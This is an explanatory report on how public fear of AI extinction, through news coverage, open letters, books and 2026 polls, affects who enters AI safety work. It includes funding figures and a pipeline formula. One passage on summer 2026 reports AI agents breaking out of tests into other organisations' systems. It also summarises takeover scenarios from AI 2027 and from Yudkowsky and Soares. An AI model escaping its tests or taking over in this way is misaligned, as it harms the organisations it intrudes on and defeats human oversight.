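# Public concern about AI risk and its effect on who enters AI safety work

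## The AI safety field and the steps from concern to a career

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm on the scale of human extinction. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people doing this work full time at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In the same years, concern about these harms spread from specialists to the press, the public and governments.

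Wider public fear of AI may have helped fill jobs in AI safety, but several steps lie between worrying about AI and holding such a job, and people drop out at every one. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A week later, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream* (2023) that more people would probably end up working on the problem, and sooner, than had seemed likely before.

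### What the field does and who pays for it

The AI safety field consists of people paid, through a salary or a grant, to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers study the internals of models to work out how they compute their answers (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or look for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer easily check (scalable oversight). Others write policy, advise governments or campaign. Field-builders bring new people in through courses, fellowships, career advice and events. It isn't always clear who counts as part of the field, since a university researcher may spend half the week on safety and the other half making models better at benchmarks.

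The large AI companies employ their own safety teams. Independent non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR study and test models from outside those companies. Governments run institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University groups and think tanks also employ people in the field.

Outside companies and governments, most of the money comes from a few philanthropic donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $570 million in donations for 2025. Of this, $409 million came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn donates, gave $35 million.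 These figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin's projections for 2026 are far higher, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI) and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Employers often depend on several of these donors at once. For example, the research non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among its principal supporters.

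The number of paid places therefore depends heavily on a handful of donors, companies and governments, though public opinion may influence their decisions.

### Extinction risk and present harms

Extinction risk is the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently removes human control. Present harms are those already happening, such as screening software that marks down women's job applications, voice-cloning scams that take pensioners' savings, and illustrators losing commissions. Researchers can count fraud victims, but their arguments about extinction have to rely on theory and the behaviour of today's weaker systems. The two also tend to require different remedies and different experts.

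This difference has produced two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. That figure probably overstates the split. The study sorted papers by keyword, and 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had used both safety and ethics vocabulary, so it describes specialists in either field better than the many authors in between.

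The two sides rarely engage with each other in their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they took up the other side's positions and combined the two sets of concerns, and 95.4% fell into the disengagement category. The same papers overlapped considerably in subject matter, particularly on transparency and weak governance.

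Some on the ethics side go further and argue that focusing on extinction does harm, because spending limited money, talent and attention on a speculative catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI systems are hurting now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. If it is right, AI safety draws some people away from another field. Whether it is right depends on what those who enter AI safety would otherwise have done, which neither study measured.

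"Concerned about AI" is too broad a category for linking public opinion to careers. Someone who fears for her job may support strict regulation and join a march, but still have no reason to apply to an organisation that tests models for signs of deception.

### How people entered before 2023

Before the subject became general news, people usually came in by a few connected routes.

- *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a machine far more capable than people could bring catastrophe, and that researchers had to learn to control such a machine before anyone built it.
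- LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction.
- Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and its university groups introduced many students to the argument.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people with similar aims. 80,000 Hours (2025) has ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016 and made it the organisation's main focus in 2025.
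- Personal contacts ran through all of these: a friend who passed on a book, or a researcher met at a retreat who suggested applying for an internship.

The best data on these routes come from a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, which asked 329 people working on, or likely to work on, global catastrophic risks to name the four strongest influences on their careers. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing and 4% named Bostrom's. News coverage does not appear in her table of common answers, which includes answers given by as few as five people.

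Bergal herself gives most of the reasons to treat these results with caution. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the same organisations whose influence it was measuring, and respondents knew that the survey came from a funder of those organisations. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Still, a field that recruited mainly through the news would be unlikely to have produced these results.

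The route into AI safety work could take years. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he found LessWrong at 14 through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky had published online. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group but still expected to go into finance, and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working in the field. He then did three internships and received an offer from Anthropic, most of a decade after he first learned the argument for AI safety.

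A forum post, *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well*, divides the history into three periods: an early period of ideas before 2016, a middle period when the first practitioners gained skills and set up programmes, and a period from 2022 when those programmes could absorb people made curious by the general excitement about AI. The post presents this as a simplified history, and one reply disputes that a field of under a thousand people counts as a success. Courses and fellowships already existed when mass attention arrived, so it is hard to credit the attention alone with whatever growth came afterwards.

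### Agreement, worry and salience

People use "public concern" to mean at least three things. Agreement is saying yes to a pollster's statement about AI risk. Worry is a feeling that varies in strength. Salience is how readily someone raises the issue unprompted and how high they rank it against other issues.

Belief in AI risk, fear of it, the priority people give it and how often they think about AI don't always go together. One person may agree that AI could end humanity, just as he agrees that an asteroid could, and feel nothing about it. Another may feel real dread whenever the subject comes up but still care much more about paying the rent. A software engineer may think about AI all day because it is changing her work, and consider talk of extinction silly.

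Agreeing with a survey statement takes a few seconds, whereas changing careers can mean giving up a salary, leaving a degree unfinished or moving to another country. People seldom do that for an issue they think about only when a pollster asks. Concern could therefore plausibly lead to a job only if the issue is highly salient to the person, the concern is about extinction or something comparably severe, and the person's skills and circumstances allow a career change. Worry probably helps make the issue salient to people who already agree that AI is a risk, though it might also make them avoid the subject.

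Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, accepted that AI could be dangerous before the issue became salient to him. By Bergal's account, he knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if someone built it, but he assumed nobody would in his lifetime. A pollster would have counted him as concerned even then. He changed his plans because of a reading group at Harvard full of people he liked and because language models kept improving.

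### From hearing the argument to holding a job

The path from public concern to employment has seven stages. A message about the risk reaches people; some of them are persuaded; some of those treat it as a priority; some see a job they could do; some apply; an employer or fellowship selects some of the applicants; and some of those selected are hired, meaning that they take up a first paid or funded position. The number of entrants is the first count multiplied by the conversion rate at each later step:

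E = R × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

E is the number of entrants over some period, and R is the number of people reached. p₁ is the share of people reached who are persuaded, p₂ is the share of the persuaded who make AI risk a priority, and so on to p₆, the share of those selected who take up a position.

The formula is only bookkeeping, but it shows that ten times the publicity would mean ten times the entrants only if the six rates stayed the same. People often overlook that condition. The figures below are invented to show what can happen when the rates change.

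| Stage | Before the publicity | After the publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Persuaded | 300,000 (30%) | 3,000,000 (30%) |
| Treating it as a priority | 6,000 (2%) | 15,000 (0.5%) |
| Seeing a job they could do | 1,500 (25%) | 3,750 (25%) |
| Applying | 600 (40%) | 1,500 (40%) |
| Selected | 60 (10%) | 60 (4%) |
| Hired | 48 (80%) | 48 (80%) |

If reach rises tenfold, applications rise two and a half times, and the number of hires stays the same, then the share of people reached who apply has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, and the share of applicants who are hired has fallen to two-fifths. Together, these two declines cancel the gain in reach (10 × ¼ × ⅖ = 1).

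The first fall, in the share of people who make AI risk a priority, comes from a change of audience. Television news reaches people who were probably less inclined to care about the subject beforehand than readers of a long philosophy book on machine intelligence. Outreach can also stop too soon. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a field-builder's checklist of where people drop out, notes that those who become interested through videos or news often never learn where to read more or whom to ask. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, got stuck at a later step. According to Bergal, he decided in high school that making human-level AI go well was important but had no idea that anyone was working on it.

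The second drop, in the share of applicants selected, comes from a limit on places. 80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that few of them have what employers want and organisations may still struggle to fill senior posts. The limit is therefore partly a shortage of suitable people, which more applications of the usual kind would not fix. Its clearest example is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship, but only a handful from qualified people for a job helping to run the fellowship.

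Funding can also limit the number of places in the field, even when donors have plenty of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that most of the available capital is held up because very few people are able to vet projects, and that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Coefficient Giving has a strong incentive to stress the shortage when recruiting, but if the post is even roughly right, more applicants will not by themselves create more places.

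The number of places can still change. Public concern can act directly on the lower steps by leading a government to open an institute or a donor to pay for fellowships. Hiring could then rise even if no more members of the public applied.

Some people also skip stages. In a comment on the field-builder's checklist, a mid-career grantmaker writes that AI safety had been "vaguely on my radar for years" before they saw a well-paid vacancy at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. They applied unsuccessfully, and only afterwards read seriously about AI safety and took a BlueDot Impact course on it. According to the checklist, many participants in research fellowships don't care much about existential risk. So some people become concerned through pursuing a job in the field, while others work in it without much concern. A complete count of entrants has to include people who never passed through the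 early stages.

Published conversion figures need similar care. 80,000 Hours writes that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them, or about one in seven, now work full time in AI safety. Many would have got there anyway. In the review's illustration, the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join, so BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 of those careers. The same page also gives a total of just over 1,000 people in the whole field in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 1,000 from BlueDot alone unless the two counts define an AI safety role differently.

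### More entrants or different entrants

Public concern could increase the number of people who enter the field, or it could change who they are: their age, profession, politics, and whether they came through effective altruism. In the invented table, 48 people get jobs in both columns, but employers choose from 600 applicants in the first and 1,500 in the second. The 48 might be almost entirely different people, which a headcount would not show.

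Applying the formula separately to each group, such as students from effective altruism groups and mid-career professionals from elsewhere, would show where each drops out. Nobody has published such counts for the whole chain, but there are signs of change in its early steps. Bergal thinks that more people now encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many encountered effective altruism first. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals making a serious effort to move into the field. Most of them came forward after reading an earlier article in the same series, so the interviews show that such people exist but are weak evidence of how many there are.

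Employers decide which applicants get in. A reader commenting on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* objects to a strong preference among AI safety organisations for hiring from within the field, and attributes it to tribalism. There may be a better reason for it, since someone who already knows the arguments needs less training. Either way, such a preference lowers p₅ for newcomers in particular, so a wave of new kinds of applicants could leave both the number and the mix of entrants about the same.

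## How warnings about advanced AI became general news

Well-known people had warned about advanced AI long before such warnings became a regular news subject. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, which made headlines in many countries. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched ten years of the Wall Street Journal for articles containing both a term for AI and a term for risk or danger. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022.

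A famous name was apparently not enough to keep the subject in the news. The most plausible cause of the change is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, still dates AI's arrival on the American national stage to that release. Readers who had previously had to imagine the machines described in warnings could now question one at home, which gave them some basis, good or bad, for guessing what its successors might do. Editors could also attach warnings to their continuing coverage of new models, investment and cheating in schools.

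The best-known warnings came within six months of ChatGPT's release, so it's hard to separate their effect on news coverage from ChatGPT's. The argument for ChatGPT's influence relies on the timing and on how quickly earlier warnings had faded from the news.

### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Wilson, in a forum post arguing for more public outreach on AI risk, writes that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed, and names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the politician Andrew Yang and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

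The number of signatures later passed 30,000, but no major laboratory paused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes all the signatories as experts, although anyone could sign through a web form.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had worked for decades on neural networks, the method behind the new systems, and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. His departure made a better story than a letter with a thousand signatures, because he had helped create the technology he was now warning about and had given up a job at a company that stood to profit from it. Journalists also already had a nickname for him, the "godfather of AI", which they give to Bengio too. The nickname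 has lasted, and one of the Journal headlines that Shen quotes is "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

The third warning was the one-sentence statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May. The statement ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about pauses and regulation could sign it. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies all signed. The following week, 80,000 Hours reported headlines across the world and a plan for President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss extinction risk in Washington.

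The pause letter had set outsiders against the companies. After the May statement, reporters could write that the people building these systems and their most eminent critics agreed on at least one sentence about the danger.

### Scenarios and books

Wilson writes that extinction "mostly dropped out of major media conversations" over the next couple of years. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, journalists mostly told the story as a fight over who ran the company. By Wilson's account, safety hardly came up in January 2025 either, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful cheap model and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a vast data-centre project. As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced a podcast episode by saying "we just stopped talking about the end of the world".

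Unlike either of them, Shen counted articles and found an upward trend across the decade, so AI risk in general can't have left the news. Both accounts could be right if the coverage shifted from extinction toward lawsuits, deepfakes and lost jobs.

In 2025, people who wanted to revive the argument published longer works. *AI 2027*, published that April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a story told largely month by month. A fictional American company uses AI systems to speed up AI research, each generation of AI helps build the next, and a Chinese rival follows close behind. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control of their systems.

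Journalists have little to describe in an abstract argument about the goals of future machines. *AI 2027* had dates, rival powers and a plot, and the New York Times wrote about it on the day it came out. But the dates also made it easy for readers to mistake one possible course of events for a firm prediction, and to dismiss the whole argument if 2027 passed uneventfully.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave reporters its thesis in the title. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose precisely what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly at odds with theirs, would have both a reason to get rid of them and the means to do it. They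 conclude that governments should stop anyone from building one. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, but a few thousand sales in a week can be enough for that, so far more people probably encountered its argument through reviews and interviews than by reading it.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people had signed at the launch. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak were again among them, but reporters wrote more about the unexpected signatories: Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; and Prince Harry and his wife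 Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

### The summer of 2026

Journalists had long reported on AI malfunctions and misuse. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts such reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The victims were usually particular people, and the stories had little to do with machines escaping control.

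Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had got out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems. These break-ins were far less serious than extinction, but they gave reporters real events, confirmed by the companies themselves, to cover alongside the theoretical risks.

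The subject then spread through social media. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X in early September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, including repeat appearances to the same person, so fewer people than that read it. It was still a very large audience for an argument that had circulated on a few forums a decade earlier.

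Little of what this audience learned was new. Axios lists estimates that had been public for some time: Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Musk's figure of up to 20%, and a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Axios attributes the shock to a difference in how people interpret probabilities. People in an AI laboratory can use 10% to mean that they don't know what an unprecedented technology will do, but almost nobody outside would board an aircraft if its maker's head of safety told them it had a 10% chance of crashing. That explains why the figures frightened people who hadn't seen them before, but not why so many people saw them that week. The summer's incidents and a warning from someone inside a leading company probably explain more of that.

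On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

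These companies' leaders had agreed in May 2023 that a danger existed, and now the heads of the two best-known AI developers were saying publicly that the work might have to slow down. The only promise either had made, however, was to give evaluators access. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 20 September and was carried by The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience. By 7 October the surge was about a month old, and it was too early to tell whether it would outlast the one in 2023.

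### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Signatures, bestseller lists and view counts show that particular warnings travelled. They don't show how much of what people read about AI concerned extinction.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the most direct count of news articles that mention existential harm from AI, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept those from national outlets with a rating for political leaning, and downloaded the full text where they could, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described harms from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. An article could count in several categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported at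 least one harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential one.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation, financial instability | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent or sexual content | 8.3% |
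| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control, AI acting against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, emissions, mining | 1.9% |

That 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything the researchers downloaded. People following AI in these outlets would have read about extinction only occasionally, even in the period that included the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement.

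The figure is approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 summaries that two of them had labelled by hand, and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves, but in some of those, over a third of the model's labels didn't match theirs. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from downloading almost three-quarters of the articles they tried, so the sample leans towards free news sites. An average over nearly three years would also hide a short burst like the one in May and June 2023.

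Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often, in 9.1% of their articles reporting harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers covering the same months, examines American outlets more closely. In writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets focused on human extinction or the loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets focused on systems that were unreliable or had safeguards that were easy to break. This comparison rests on selected examples, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. Still, it is consistent with Bannon's signing of the superintelligence statement, and it suggests that extinction coverage was reaching people well beyond the universities and forums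 from which the field had recruited.

Newspapers also tended to blend extinction with other subjects. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a statistical model of word meanings to find recurring themes in 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024. They labelled one theme "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk). The terms closest to it included "doomsday", but also "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", which probably come from a separate movement against military robots. Newspaper readers could easily have thought the worry was about such weapons. By contrast, the study found a separate existential-risk theme in nearly 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, close to "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out".

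In 2017, Fast and Horvitz published an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, cited by Anthis and colleagues. It found that fear of losing control of AI was already growing, as were hopes for AI in healthcare.

Shen's figures for the Wall Street Journal call for similar caution, because the rise to 7.70% covers every kind of AI risk and a keyword search also picks up articles that mention AI and an unrelated danger. To check, Shen sorted the articles into 18 themes and reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each. In four themes, at most three of the 20 discussed any harm from AI.

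Shen then compared the remaining 14 themes with a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. None matched the kind that includes dangerous failures of AI systems closely enough to register. The method sets weak matches to zero, so the Journal may still have covered such failures, but they evidently didn't form a major theme. One of Shen's daily measures peaked mainly when governments and companies acted, for example when the EU passed its AI Act or technology firms made voluntary safety commitments. Some coverage of AI risk therefore followed political action and can't have prompted it.

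The only count for 2026 is partial, covering January to June. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets for CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to corporate communications departments. Negative articles rose from 13% of coverage in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026, but the concerns behind them were mostly about immediate risks. Cybercrime and misinformation overtook the leading risk of 2025, AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight. Sanchis tracked "AI as an existential threat" as one of 16 storylines, and it was not among the top four, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an AI arms race.

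The sample is small, at about 12 articles per outlet over six months, but it is consistent with the remark on the podcast in March that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. If extinction was a minor storyline until June, the surge in September was sudden. No comparable count yet covers July to September, so the size of the change is unknown.

### Hype and distraction

Critics have objected to this coverage almost from the start. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the public gets "the science-fiction version of the AI story". It cites a May 2023 Columbia University study, which found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of generative AI, and a British analysis of early 2023, which found many sensational headlines. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who later worked on the 27-country count, called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's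 understanding of AI".

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a longer study with milder findings. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen examined coverage of AI in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and found it more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. The two sets of findings could both be true, since the earlier ones concern headlines and first reactions to a new product, while these concern three serious newspapers over three years.

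A sharper version of the criticism is that these warnings can serve a company's financial interests, because investors may hear a claim that its product might end the world as a boast about how powerful the product is. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed the researcher who had resigned. Axios reports that many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. This kind of suspicion also had some basis in 2023, when Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company.

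The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that other signatories had no need to promote an AI company's products. Hinton gave up his post at Google, and Bengio and Russell are university professors. Axios makes a related point about Hubinger, that prominent researchers had been saying much the same for years, long before there was a share sale to promote. Independence from the companies doesn't make these people right about extinction, but it does make marketing a poor explanation of why they warn about it.

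The signatures also suggest that the hype criticism applies best to warnings that require nothing of the companies. Company leaders signed one such statement but not the one that called for a ban. This is what one would expect if extinction talk were mainly advertising, but also if the leaders sincerely feared the technology and still wanted to build it. Amodei's essay is harder to explain as advertising because he called for his own industry to slow down, although a company near the front might gain from a slowdown that held its rivals back.

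Journalists' choice of sources also supports the criticism. In Sanchis's sample, chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the people commenting on AI, and academics 14%. Musk, Altman and Amodei received three-quarters of the mentions of the ten leading company heads. A reader would therefore hear about AI, including its dangers, mostly from people with a financial interest in it, even though many of those most worried about extinction have none.

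Reporters couldn't settle whether the warnings are well founded by choosing better sources. A review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, summarised in the University of Fribourg's *AI going rogue?* (2026), found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. A reporter who quotes a professor's 10% estimate of that risk is passing on a judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

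The other long-standing complaint is that warnings about advanced AI distract from the harm AI is already doing. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this argument within days of the pause letter's publication. The letter had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models. They wanted attention on exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies, and thought the letter added to the hype about what AI could do.

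The evidence so far suggests that extinction has not crowded present harms out of the news or out of readers' minds. In the 27-country sample, articles reporting societal harms outnumbered those reporting existential ones by seven to one. In experiments from the University of Zurich, people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained just as aware of present threats. The article counts would miss a few weeks in which extinction pushed everything else off the front page, and they don't measure which harms officials and donors took up after reading the news. They also end before September 2026, when extinction drew more attention than ever before.

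## What opinion polls say about fear of extinction from AI

In September 2026, 63% or 73% of Americans, depending on the poll, agreed with some version of the claim that AI might threaten the survival of humanity. Yet a few months earlier, only 6% of American voters had listed AI among their two most important issues. Both results can be right, because people can believe AI is a threat without considering it a top issue. The 6% figure is probably more relevant to career choices.

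### The September polls

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of adults said they were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. According to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

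The London research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. It asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

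In an online poll completed on 20 September, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about slowing AI development, not about extinction. 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer. When asked to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important for the United States than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% said staying ahead was more important.

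| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question in brief | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

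Two more polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast".

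People who are very concerned about AI threatening human survival may be thinking mainly of human misuse, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, rather than AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many AI safety researchers work on misuse too, but much of the field's technical work concerns AI systems acting against people's wishes, as did most of the warnings that made the news in September.

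In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought these leaders were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

### How questions and answer options move the result

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, nearly six months before Quinnipiac's poll, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 45% is 28 points below Quinnipiac's 73%.

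Some of the 28-point gap comes from people without an opinion. In YouGov's online poll, 18% of respondents were "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the undecided from YouGov's poll raises the share who were concerned from 45% to 55%, so the handling of undecided people could explain about ten points of the gap.

The wording probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two polls. The claim that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival is weaker than the claim that it "will" end the human race, so more people can accept it. Quinnipiac also uses live telephone interviewers, and some people may not want to sound unconcerned about human survival to a stranger. The summer's incidents and the September warnings came between the two polls and may have increased actual concern. Nobody asked the same people both questions in the same week, so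 it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

Respondents may use "concerned" to describe how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. A question about likelihood avoids some of this ambiguity. On 10 September 2026, for example, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". But "realistic" could mean probable to one respondent and only possible to another.

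A YouGov poll from April 2023 gives some idea of how little it takes for people to call themselves concerned. YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine ways the human race might end:

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
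| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction. A quarter expressed concern about an alien invasion, so some of the 46% who were concerned about AI were probably ready to say yes to any alarming possibility. The ranking is more informative than the percentage. Respondents were more concerned about AI than about aliens or asteroids, but much less concerned about it than about nuclear war.

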